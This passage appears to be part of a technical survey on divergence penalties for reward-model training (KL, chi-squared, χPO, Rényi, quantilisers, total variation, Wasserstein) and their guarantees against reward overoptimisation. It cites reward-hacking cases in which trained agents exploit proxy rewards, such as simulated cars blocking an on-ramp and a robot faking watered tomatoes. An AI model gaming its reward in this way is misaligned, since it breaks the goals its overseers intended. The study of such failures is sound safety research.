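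Let e(y) be the learned reward minus the true reward for response y. Its average under the policy is

Σ policy(y) · e(y) = Σ ref(y) · t(y) · e(y)

The right-hand side is the reference average of a product. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most the root-mean-square of t times the root-mean-square of e, both taken over the reference. The reference average of t² equals the policy average of t, which is the coverage coefficient, 1 + chi-squared. Therefore

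average error under the policy ≤ √(coverage coefficient) · root-mean-square error under ref

The policy's average error is at most 10.05 times the root-mean-square error under the reference in the main case, and at most 10^48 times in the variant. Developers can estimate the error under the reference by testing the reward model on fresh samples from the reference, then use the inequality to estimate a bound on the policy's average error.

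The main case can come very close to this limit. Suppose the reward model overrates every response in B by 100 and makes no other errors. The root-mean-square error under the reference is only 0.1, but the policy's average error is 1.

For other errors, the limit is far too high. If no error exceeds 1, a policy that puts 1% of its probability on B adds at most 0.01 to the average error, however rare B is. The coverage coefficient is most informative when errors can be very large, or when the policy moves most of its probability onto rare outputs.

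The inequality is useful only if the averages of t² and e² over the reference are finite. This is a much weaker condition than KL needs, since heavy-tailed errors can have finite variance. Suppose a score exceeds x with probability x^−3 under the reference for every x ≥ 1. A policy can then raise the average score by any amount with almost no KL divergence. But the score's standard deviation under the reference is 0.87, and applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the rise shows that it is at most 0.87 times the square root of the chi-squared divergence.

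The earlier heavy-tailed example, with probability x^−2, has infinite variance, so in principle a chi-squared limit fails there too, but very slowly. The policies in that example all have a chi-squared of about 100, even as their KL approaches zero. To raise the mean by 20 with a chi-squared of 1, a policy would have to use responses with scores above 10^80.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses the same inequality to compare two learned rewards. Switching between them changes the gain in true reward by at most the product of two standard deviations, that of the true reward and that of the difference between the two trained policies' probability ratios.

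### χPO

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a training method called χPO. They study offline alignment, where the learner has a fixed set of response pairs drawn from the reference, each labeled with the preferred response. They assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response is a logistic function of the difference between the two true rewards.

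Some policies are much harder to evaluate than others from a fixed dataset. Under a single-policy guarantee, the learner will do nearly as well as any chosen comparison policy, given enough data for that policy's coverage coefficient. An all-policy guarantee requires enough data for the worst-covered policy the learner could have picked. Standard KL methods have only an all-policy guarantee. They may do worse than a well-covered policy because they select a badly covered one whose reward they have overestimated.

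By the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, the learner can overestimate the learned policy's reward by about ε√C, where ε is the reward model's error on reference samples and C is the policy's coverage coefficient. A chi-squared penalty subtracts about βC. Since C grows faster than its square root, the difference ε√C − βC never exceeds ε²/(4β), however far the policy moves. A KL penalty gives no such bound because C can be enormous while the KL is small, as in the variant.

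Huang and colleagues illustrate the failure with four actions and n preference pairs. The reference policy takes action 0 with probability 1/2, actions 1 and 2 with probability 1/(2n) each, and action 3 otherwise. Action 0 has a reward of 1/2, action 1 has a reward of 1, and the other two have a reward of 0. The learner must determine from the data whether action 1 or action 2 has the reward of 1. The data have a substantial chance of including neither action, in which case the learner may wrongly assign that reward to action 2.

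With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the best policy under a KL penalty takes the worthless action 2 about 96% of the time. The probability of action 0, the best action in the data, falls from 50% to 4%. Under χPO's penalty with the same β, the best policy takes action 2 only about 0.5% of the time.

KL would do well in this example with a larger β. At β = 0.145, which is close to its best value here, the KL policy falls only 0.03 short of always taking action 0. χPO falls about 0.003 short at β = 0.05, which is also close to its best value. The simple example therefore shows a disadvantage for KL but not a complete failure. Huang and colleagues extend the failure to every β with a more elaborate construction.

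### The link function and the ratio cap

χPO modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty so that β log t, plus a constant, stands for a response's reward. It then adjusts the policy until these implied rewards predict the human preferences. χPO replaces log t with the link function

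φ(t) = t + log t

It also clips the difference between the two implied rewards so that extreme ratios can't dominate training. The change is about one line of code.

The link function is the marginal penalty of half the chi-squared divergence plus KL. Chi-squared alone would not work because its optimal policy can give some responses zero probability. The KL term prevents this because log t goes to negative infinity as t approaches zero. The KL term's weight can be very small without changing the guarantee.

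The t term caps the best policy's ratios. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. Some response always has t ≤ 1 and therefore φ(t) ≤ 1. No other response's φ(t) can be more than R/β higher, so no t can exceed 1 + R/β. Under KL alone, t can be as large as exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the cap is 21 for χPO and about 500 million for KL.

The main theorem compares χPO with any policy that has coverage coefficient C. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall in true reward is at most a constant times

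V · e^(2R) · √(C · L/n) + β · C + V² · e^(4R) · L/(β · n)

Here n is the number of preference pairs, L is the logarithm of the number of candidate policies divided by δ, and V limits the range of the implied rewards. The βC term is the harm from a penalty that is too strong, and the last term is the harm from one that is too weak. With the best β, only the first term matters, and the number of pairs needed for a shortfall of ε grows as C/ε².

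Choosing that β requires knowing C. A developer who doesn't know C can still get a guarantee, but with C² under the square root instead of C. The factor e^(2R) can also be large. It is about 7.4 when R = 1 and about 22,000 when R = 5. Huang and colleagues attribute this factor to the Bradley–Terry model, in which people almost always prefer the better response when rewards are far apart, so their choices give little information about the size of the gap. The theorem also assumes the network can represent the best policy under the combined penalty.

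People's preferences may not fit any reward function. For example, they may prefer summary 1 to summary 2, summary 2 to summary 3, and summary 3 to summary 1. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can then have a single-policy guarantee, no matter how much data it has. An iterative version of χPO still has a guarantee, but it requires a stronger coverage condition.

### Rare but good behaviour

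The ratio cap limits good outputs as well as bad ones. Suppose B consists of correct proofs that the reference writes once in a million attempts. With a cap of 21, the trained policy writes them at most 21 times in a million. Getting a correct proof half the time requires an R/β of about 500,000 under chi-squared, but only 13.8 under KL. With such a weak chi-squared penalty, gibberish that is just as rare and gets the same reward could also reach half of the outputs, because any penalty that depends only on t is the same for both.

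The objection is weak for offline alignment, because if the dataset contains no examples of B, the learner has no evidence that B is good, and a method that favoured it would be guessing. The objection is much stronger when the policy generates new outputs during training and a reliable checker scores them. A correct proof is then equally valuable whether or not the reference was likely to write it, and a tight cap only delays learning.

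Developers can relax the cap in stages by replacing the reference with the current policy after each stage, as some already do in KL-penalised training. With R/β = 20, each stage of χPO's penalty can make a very rare output about 18 times more likely. An output that starts at one in a million could dominate after about five stages, and one that starts at 10^−100 after about eighty. The protection weakens by the same factor at each stage, so staging is safe only if developers also retrain or check the reward model on samples from each new reference.

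### χPO on summaries

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. The reference was a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, and GPT-4o judged whether each trained model's summaries beat baseline summaries. The table gives win rates in per cent, with standard errors over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
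| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

With the standard settings in the top row, the methods are indistinguishable. χPO's advantage appears when training runs too long or β is too small, and it is very large at β = 0.005. But the same β gives χPO a stronger penalty, because χPO adds a chi-squared term to the KL term. Its policies also stayed closer to the reference in KL. The experiment is therefore good evidence that χPO is easier to tune, but not that it produces better summaries than a well-tuned DPO. χPO also got worse after four passes at β = 0.05, so it did not eliminate overoptimisation.

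### Correlated proxies

χPO assumes that a reward model learns from preferences. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a similar penalty for any proxy reward, including one written by hand. They ask only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ over the situations and actions that the reference encounters. They say that reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than the reference's.

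Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the improvement in true reward:

(rise in true reward)/σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) · [ (rise in proxy reward)/σ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²) · chi-squared) ]

where σ_true and σ_proxy are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference. To prove it, rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference, and subtract ρ times the true reward from the proxy. What remains is the part of the proxy that the true reward does not predict. It has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ² under the reference, so by Cauchy–Schwarz its average under the policy is at most √((1 − ρ²) · chi-squared). Rearranging gives the theorem.

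Suppose ρ = 0.8 and the policy keeps only the half of the reference's outputs with the highest proxy rewards. Chi-squared is then 1, and the subtracted term is 0.6. If the proxy reward has a Gaussian distribution, its average rises by 0.80 standard deviations, and the theorem guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.25 of its own standard deviations. For the policy in the worked example, the subtracted term is 6. Only 1% of that policy's outputs are in B, so each response in B would have to score about 600 standard deviations above average before the theorem guaranteed any improvement.

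A policy that maximises the right-hand side cannot do worse than the reference, because the reference scores zero, but it may not do better. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every ρ between 0 and 1, there are problems where some policy improves both rewards but the right-hand side is never positive. The theorem also does not help when the only way to improve is to do something the reference never does, because chi-squared is then infinite.

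### Penalising states as well as actions

In tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the occupancy measure, the distribution of states and actions that a policy encounters over time. The usual penalty compares the two policies' actions in each state, so it can miss small changes whose effects accumulate. In one of their examples, which simulates a diabetic patient, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference at each step takes similar actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee a lower bound on the improvement in true reward.

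The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one response and stops, but they differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, because an early action changes what the agent encounters later.

The occupancy measure has no simple formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the policy's states and actions from the reference's. The penalty is larger for states and actions that the discriminator rates as more likely to come from the policy. Training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy.

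They tested the method in five environments:

- In a traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed and the true reward depends on commuting time. Without a penalty, the controlled cars blocked a motorway on-ramp, which kept the traffic on the motorway moving fast.
- In a pandemic simulator, the proxy ignores the political cost of some decisions.
- In the insulin task, the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
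- In RLHF, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but can also earn proxy reward by standing where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

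| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared, states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
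| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |

Whether the penalty compared actions or states usually mattered more than which divergence it used. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, penalties on actions gave almost no improvement over the reference, while penalties on states gave clear gains with either divergence. Chi-squared was much better than KL only in the tomato task, and KL had the best result in the pandemic task. In RLHF, the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs.

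These results also assume choosing the best penalty strength using the true reward, which is impossible when the true reward is unknown. Chi-squared tended to work over a wider range of strengths, and the theorem suggests a starting value, σ_proxy · √(1 − ρ²), which a developer could estimate from a sample of carefully judged reference behaviour. There is no similar formula for KL.

### Rényi divergence

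The Rényi divergences connect KL and chi-squared. For an order a, other than 0, 1 or infinity, the definition is

D_a(policy‖ref) = log( Σ policy(y)^a · ref(y)^(1 − a) ) / (a − 1)

For orders above 1, the sum is the policy average of t^(a − 1), so higher orders give large ratios more weight. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) shows that the divergence never decreases as the order rises. At order 1 it is KL. At order 2 it is log(1 + chi-squared), the logarithm of the coverage coefficient, and at order infinity it is the logarithm of the largest ratio. The table gives the values for the worked example, including a case where the reference never produces B.

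| Order | q = 10^−6 | q = 10^−100 | q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ | 0.0099 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
| 1 (reverse KL) | 0.082 | 2.25 | infinite |
| 2 | 4.6 | 221 | infinite |
| Infinity | 9.2 | 226 | infinite |

Rényi divergences of order below 1 depend only weakly on how rare B is, and they stay finite as long as the two policies share some outputs. Those of order 1 and above are infinite whenever the policy gives any probability to an output that the reference never produces.

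The same limit on the divergence is much stricter at a higher order. With q = 10^−6 and a limit of 4.6 nats, KL allows B to make up about 38% of the policy's outputs. Order 2 allows 1%, and order infinity allows 0.01%.

Subtracting a Rényi divergence from the reward gives weaker protection than subtracting chi-squared. If the policy moves entirely onto B, the Rényi divergence is log(1/q), or 13.8 nats, at every order. Under an order-2 penalty, the best policy therefore switches almost completely to B once B's reward advantage reaches about 13.8β. Under KL, the same advantage gives B half of the outputs. A chi-squared penalty would require an advantage of about 2,000,000β for such a switch, even though the order-2 divergence is a logarithmic function of chi-squared. Developers who want the protection of chi-squared should therefore penalise chi-squared or cap the Rényi divergence.

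High orders can also be too strict for continuous actions. For two Gaussian policies of equal width σ whose means differ by d, the Rényi divergence of order a is a · d²/(2σ²) (van Erven and Harremoës). In the earlier robot example, with d = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, KL is 12.5 nats and the order-2 divergence is 25 nats, which makes chi-squared about 7 × 10^10. If the policy's variance is at least twice the reference's, the order-2 divergence is infinite even when the means are equal. An overconfident reference would therefore be a bigger problem for a chi-squared penalty than for KL.

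### Rényi bounds on reward

Mroueh uses orders between 0 and 1 to tighten the KL limit on reward gains. Suppose the reward's tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's under both policies, with scale σ_policy under the trained policy and σ_ref under the reference. Then for every order a between 0 and 1,

rise in reward ≤ √( 2 · ((1 − a) · σ_policy² + a · σ_ref²) · D_a / a )

As a approaches 1, this becomes the earlier bound with reverse KL. As a approaches 0, D_a/a becomes the forward KL and only σ_policy matters. If both scales are 1 in the worked example, the reverse KL bound is 0.41 and the forward KL bound is 0.14.

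The improvement depends on the policy's own rewards having light tails. A policy that exploits rare outputs with extreme scores has a large σ_policy, which weakens the bound when developers need it. Mroueh also notes that constraining a low-order divergence may limit useful gains, and cites experiments by Wang and colleagues in which divergences related to these orders improved the reward less than KL did.

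Mroueh's bound on the gain that developers measure from a finite sample uses Rényi divergences of order above 1. It adds a term equal to the gap between the Rényi divergence and KL, divided by the order. At order 2 this term is about 2.3 in the main case and 109 in the variant, so when a policy has very large ratios, a sample average can be a poor estimate of its true average.

Best-of-N sampling, by contrast, keeps both divergences from the reference policy bounded. Mroueh shows that its chi-squared divergence is at most (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), or about 255 for N = 512, and that its Rényi divergence rises with the order to a limit of at most log N. No response can become more than N times as likely as under the reference policy, because it has only N chances to appear in the sample.

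### Hard caps and quantilisers

A limit on the Rényi divergence of order infinity is a hard cap on t. If t never exceeds K, then for any harm that is never negative,

average harm under the policy = Σ ref(y) · t(y) · harm(y) ≤ K · average harm under ref

The developer only has to trust that the reference policy does little harm on average. Nobody needs to know which outputs are harmful, and the harm can have infinite variance.

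The policy that gets the most reward under such a cap is a quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a paper for a 2016 workshop. It ranks the reference's outputs by reward and samples from the top fraction p, keeping their relative probabilities. This multiplies the probability of each output in that fraction by 1/p. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a quantiliser that uses the top 10% and so has an expected cost at most ten times the reference's.

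The quantiliser gets the most reward of any policy with this guarantee. Because all the harm might come from a single output, the guarantee of at most K times the reference's harm holds only if t is at most K for every output. Under that cap, a policy maximises reward by raising the best outputs to K times their reference probability until the probabilities add up to one, which is what the quantiliser does.

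A quantiliser is also the reference policy conditioned on the reward being in the top fraction p. van Erven and Harremoës show that the Rényi divergence from the reference is then the same at every order, here log(1/p), which is 2.3 nats for the top 10%. For this kind of policy, KL determines the largest ratio. But a KL limit of 2.3 nats also allows policies with far larger ratios, including the one in the worked example, whose largest ratio is 10,000.

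Capping t at 10 would keep B at or below one in 100,000 outputs in the main case, whether B contains gibberish or correct proofs.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee holds. Carey splits true performance into the proxy reward and an unknown remainder, and assumes the remainder is acceptable on average across the demonstrations. If the remainder has an upper limit, quantilisers give the best guarantee. Without an upper limit, a few excellent demonstrations could offset some terrible ones in the average, and a quantiliser might discard the excellent ones and keep the terrible ones. If the remainder has no lower limit either, only pure imitation has a guarantee. If it has only a lower limit, pure imitation or pure optimisation gives a better guarantee than any quantiliser. If a policy ever does something the demonstrations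 never do, its loss can be unlimited.

Carey then trained quantilisers on human demonstrations in three simulated tasks. The optimisers all exploited the proxy. In a driving task that rewarded being far to the right, the car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of reaching the finish. In a hopping task that rewarded leaning forward, the robot fell over, and in a pinball game the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers. The quantilisers beat the optimisers on true performance in every task. Only the top-1% quantiliser in the hopping task did substantially better than imitating all the demonstrations, and quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks.

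The theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball game, so the results do not follow the theory closely. Limited data may be part of the reason, since the top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is only about four. The quantilisers were also neural networks that approximated the selected demonstrations, and the cap on t may not hold for an approximation.

Repeated decisions are a further difficulty. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. *SPoRt* (2025) presents a method for training policies with a certified limit on safety violations, but this limit loosens quickly as the number of actions grows. If t is at most K for each action, the probability of a violation over T actions is at most K^T times the reference policy's. With K = 1.01, that factor is 2.7 after 100 actions and about 21,000 after 1,000. The paper therefore recommends this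 bound for short tasks.

Capping the ratio for a whole episode avoids the multiplication but leaves the policy much less freedom at each step. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* generalises quantilisers to repeated decisions by adding a penalty to the reward, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the resulting policy. It assumes a finite number of states, and a language model has too many possible conversations to list.

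## Total variation and Wasserstein distance

Total variation never exceeds 1, whereas penalties such as chi-squared become very large when the policy uses outputs that are rare enough under the reference. Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between the two policies' probabilities, which equals the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of outputs. In the worked example, the set with the largest difference is B, so total variation is α − q. This is about 0.01 whether q is 10^−6, 10^−100 or zero.

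| Change from the reference | KL in nats | Chi-squared | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| B rises to 1%, q = 10^−6 | 0.082 | 100 | 0.01 |
| B rises to 1%, q = 10^−100 | 2.25 | 10^96 | 0.01 |
| B rises to 1%, q = 0 | infinite | infinite | 0.01 |
| Two equally common answers move to 51% and 49% | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 0.01 |
| Half of the outputs disappear and the rest double | 0.69 | 1 | 0.5 |

A developer who knows only that total variation is 0.01 can't tell whether the policy has started producing outputs that the reference policy never produces or has become slightly more likely to give one common answer.

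### A limit for bounded rewards

Total variation does limit how far the average of any bounded quantity can move:

change in average ≤ (highest value − lowest value) · total variation

Charalambous, Tzortzis and colleagues (2013), in *Extremum Problems with Total Variation Distance and their Applications*, prove this by separating the probability that some outputs gain from the probability that others lose. Both amounts equal the total variation. The average rises most when all the gained probability goes to outputs with the highest value and all the lost probability comes from outputs with the lowest. The argument holds even if the policies share no outputs. If a harm is rated from 0 to 1, the policy in the worked example can raise the average harm by at most 0.01, whatever B contains.

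If the reward has no maximum, a bound on total variation does not limit how much the average reward can rise, even when the reward has light tails under the reference policy. Suppose the reward is Gaussian under the reference with a standard deviation of 1. Moving 1% of the probability to outputs that score a million raises the average by about 10,000 with a total variation of only 0.01. The new policy's KL divergence from the reference is about five billion nats.

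### The best policy under a total variation penalty

Suppose training maximises expected reward minus β times the total variation distance from the reference policy. Starting from the reference, moving a small amount of probability δ from one output to another raises the penalty by βδ and the expected reward by δ times the difference in their rewards. The move is worthwhile if that difference is greater than β, and the best destination is always the output with the highest reward. The optimal policy therefore moves all the probability to that output from every output whose reward is more than β lower. All other outputs keep their reference probability.

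| Response | Reward | Reference | Optimum, β = 0.9 | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

At β = 0.5, half of the probability goes to response 4, which the reference never produces. Response 3 gains no probability, even though it scores nearly as well and the reference produces it a fifth of the time.

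A learned reward for a language model is likely to be wrong about the text it scores highest out of all possible texts. A policy that always wrote the sequence from the earlier automated search of the Starling reward model would have a penalty of about 1,340β under KL but only β under total variation, where β is the largest penalty any policy can have.

Replacing the penalty with a limit gives a similar result. Charalambous and colleagues show that the best policy within a limit c moves c of the probability to the highest-reward outputs, taking it from the lowest-reward outputs first. If B has the highest reward, a limit of 0.01 lets the policy produce B about 1% of the time, however small q is.

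### Cohen and colleagues' theorem

Cohen and colleagues prove a related result for agents that take many actions. They consider the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose total variation distance from the reference, measured over the whole sequence of future actions, stays within a limit. Any action that this policy takes more often than the reference does must begin a plan with the highest achievable expected reward.

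The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best policy within the limit takes some worse action more often than the reference does. Then at least one complete sequence beginning with that action is also more likely than under the reference. We can move a little probability from that sequence to one that begins with a better action and continues optimally. Removing it lowers total variation, because the sequence was above its reference probability, and adding it elsewhere raises total variation by at most the same amount. The new policy is still within the limit and has a higher expected reward, so the original was not the best.

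The theorem holds even if the reference is a perfect copy of the people the developers trust. This is a serious weakness, because developers keep a policy close to a reference when they suspect that the highest-reward behaviour is bad. A finite KL limit still rules out anything the trusted people would never do.

A total variation limit still gives some protection. With a limit of 0.01 over an agent's lifetime, no outcome's probability can exceed its probability under the reference policy by more than 0.01. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward can't rise by more than 0.01 either. A limit low enough to keep the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe to at most one in a million would allow almost no improvement in expected reward.

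A KL limit allows more improvement than a total variation limit for the same protection. To permit a policy that drops the worse half of the reference's outputs and doubles the probability of the rest, the limit must be at least 0.5 for total variation or 0.69 nats for KL. That total variation limit would let B make up half of the policy's outputs, however rare B is under the reference. The KL limit would allow B a share of about 7% when q = 10^−6, 0.3% when q = 10^−100 and nothing when q = 0.

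Limiting total variation at each token is weaker still. With a limit of 0.001 per token, 63% of a policy's 1,000-token responses could contain at least one token that the reference would never write.

### Wasserstein distance

Total variation treats any two different outputs as equally far apart. Wasserstein distance instead uses a distance d(x, y) between outputs, which the developer chooses. It is defined through transport plans. A plan specifies how much probability to move from each output x to each output y so that the reference's distribution becomes the policy's. Its cost is the sum of each amount multiplied by the distance it moves, and the Wasserstein distance W is the cost of the cheapest plan:

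W(policy, ref) = minimum over plans of Σ plan(x, y) · d(x, y)

*Provably Convergent Policy Optimization via Metric-aware Trust Region Methods* (Song, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a small game in which a player can move left, move right or pick something up. The paper sets the distance between left and right to 1 and the distance between picking up and either move to 4. Suppose the probabilities in one position are as follows.

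| Action | Reference | Policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.3 |
| Pick up | 0.3 | 0.4 | +0.1 |

The optimal plan moves 0.3 of the probability from left to right, a distance of 1, and 0.1 from left to picking up, a distance of 4. The Wasserstein distance is therefore 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.7. If the whole 0.4 had moved from left to picking up, the Wasserstein distance would be 1.6. Total variation is 0.4 in both cases.

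There is also a dual form, which doesn't mention plans. A function h is 1-Lipschitz if its values at any two outputs differ by no more than the distance between them. Then

W(policy, ref) = maximum over 1-Lipschitz h of (average of h under policy − average of h under ref)

In the game, let h be 0 for left, 1 for right and 4 for picking up. Its average is 2.0 under the policy and 1.3 under the reference, a difference of 0.7. For any 1-Lipschitz function such as h, this difference is a lower bound on the average distance a plan moves probability. The plan above attains 0.7, so it is optimal.

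The dual form also implies that if harm changes by at most L per unit of distance, its average under the policy can exceed its average under the reference by at most L · W. Unlike the total variation bound, this holds even when harm has no upper limit.

### The best policy under a Wasserstein penalty

A short argument finds the optimum. For a given plan, the expected reward is the sum of plan(x, y) · r(y), and the penalty is β times the sum of plan(x, y) · d(x, y). The objective is therefore

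Σ plan(x, y) · ( r(y) − β · d(x, y) )

The only requirement is that the amounts leaving each x add up to ref(x), so all the probability at x should go to the output y with the highest value of r(y) − β · d(x, y), which may be x itself. Song and colleagues derive this rule for successive policy updates, with the policy before each update as the reference. Gozlan and Léonard (2010) note in *Transport Inequalities. A Survey* that Wasserstein distance equals total variation if the distance between any two different outputs is 1. In that case, the rule becomes the threshold rule above.

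The rule does not include the reference probability of the destination y. If every output in B is at distance D from all other outputs, the Wasserstein distance in the worked example is about 0.01 · D whether q is 10^−6, 10^−100 or 0.

Wasserstein distance is most useful when the policies have few or no outputs in common. If two deterministic robot policies choose actions 0.001 apart, their KL is infinite and their total variation is 1, the same as if the actions were a metre apart. Their Wasserstein distance is 0.001, so reducing it moves the policy gradually towards the reference. Work on generative adversarial networks illustrates this with two parallel lines. Wasserstein distance is also much less sensitive to an overconfident reference. In the earlier example of Gaussian policies whose means differ by 0.5, it stays at about 0.5 as the reference's standard deviation shrinks, while KL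 grows without bound.

### Choosing the distance between outputs

These advantages depend on the chosen distance. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na et al., 2026) gives an example where a good choice helps. When asked what is in a picture of a small cat, the reference usually answers "cat", one policy usually answers "kitten", and another usually answers "table". If the reference never uses either "kitten" or "table", KL is infinite for both policies, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same for both. With a distance based on meaning, the "kitten" policy is much closer to the reference than the "table" policy is. This is right because a near-synonym should be penalized only lightly, even if the reference never uses it.

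A small change in wording can also reverse the meaning. Suppose the reference correctly answers "These tablets are unsafe to take together", and the policy changes "unsafe" to "safe". If the distance counts changed words, the new answer is no farther from the original than one that changes "tablets" to "pills", and a harmless paraphrase that changes five words is five times as far.

Distances between learned word vectors could make the problem worse, because opposites often appear in similar contexts and so can have similar vectors. If the distance between the two answers about the tablets were 0.05, a Wasserstein limit of 0.01 would let the policy give the wrong answer 20% of the time. The guarantee about harm still holds, but L is large because harm rises steeply over a short distance. To compute a distance that always kept safe and unsafe advice far apart, a developer would need a way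 to recognise unsafe advice, which could also be used to improve the reward.

Under a Wasserstein penalty, the optimal policy moves probability from each reference output to whichever nearby output gains the most reward for the distance moved. If small edits can raise the reward model's score without improving the answer, the penalty favours those edits over larger changes that would improve it.

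The scale of the distance also matters. In the game, Song and colleagues limited each update to a Wasserstein distance of 1 in one run and a KL of 1 in another. The Wasserstein run found the best policy in fewer updates because it could replace left with right in several positions at once. But one unit of their distance isn't comparable to one nat. If all the distances had been doubled, a limit of 1 would have allowed half as many of these replacements.

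Wasserstein distance also takes a lot of computation. A plan for a single token from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about a billion entries, and a plan for whole responses would be too large to list. Song and colleagues and Na and colleagues therefore use an approximation called the Sinkhorn distance, which favours plans that spread probability widely and is much faster to compute. Na and colleagues apply it one token at a time, in experiments that a later section covers.

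### Outputs that the reference never produces

A total variation or Wasserstein penalty does not rule out an output merely because the reference gives it zero probability. This helps when the zero is accidental. For example, top-k sampling can give a good word zero probability, and a policy should be free to use that word. A policy should also be free to produce correct proofs that are rare under the reference, when a reliable program checks them. Under total variation, such proofs dominate once their reward advantage exceeds β, however rare they are.

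This is a disadvantage when the reference policy's zero probability for an action is informative. For example, trusted people may never take an action because they know it is dangerous. In such cases, developers could ban unsupported outputs separately and use total variation or Wasserstein distance only to compare the rest. The earlier analysis of forward KL with a fixed dataset needed the same kind of ban. For a language model, developers would also have to decide how rare an output must be before they ban it.

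### Inequalities between the measures

A small KL guarantees a small total variation. This is Pinsker's inequality:

total variation ≤ √(KL/2)

To see why, let A be the set of outputs more likely under the policy than under the reference. Total variation is the difference between the two probabilities of A. Recording only whether each output belongs to A cannot increase KL, so we only need to prove the inequality for two outcomes, where calculus gives KL ≥ 2 · (difference in probability)².

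Pinsker's inequality is almost exact for the shift from 50% to 51% in the table, but very loose for rare outputs. In the main case, it bounds total variation by 0.20, while the true value is 0.01. In the variant, the bound is 1.06, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, total variation ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)), always gives a bound below 1 when KL is finite, but in the variant it is still 0.95. Total variation is symmetric, so both inequalities also hold with forward KL. Pinsker's bound is then 0.07 for either value of q.

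Total variation gives no general upper bound on KL. A total variation of 0.01 is compatible with any KL above 0.0002 nats, including an infinite one.

Similar results for Wasserstein distance, called transport inequalities, depend on how far apart the reference's outputs tend to be. If no two outputs are more than D apart, W is at most D times the total variation, and therefore at most D · √(KL/2). If distances have no upper limit, the best one can hope for is an inequality of the form

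W ≤ K · √KL

with the same finite K for every policy. Bobkov and Duggal (2025), in *Weighted CKP Inequalities Involving Rényi Divergence Powers*, give the exact condition for this. For some c > 0, the reference average of exp(c · distance²) must be finite, where the distance is from any fixed output. In other words, distances must have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.

This restates the earlier Donsker–Varadhan limit on light-tailed reward errors, because Wasserstein distance is the largest increase in the average of any 1-Lipschitz function. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) credits Bobkov and Götze with the first proof that the transport inequality is equivalent to Gaussian-like tails for these functions. Gozlan and Léonard present a theorem of Talagrand's which implies that W ≤ σ · √(2 · KL) for a one-dimensional Gaussian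 reference with standard deviation σ. The two sides are equal when the policy only shifts the reference's mean. In the robot example, with σ = 0.1 and a KL of 12.5, both sides are 0.5.

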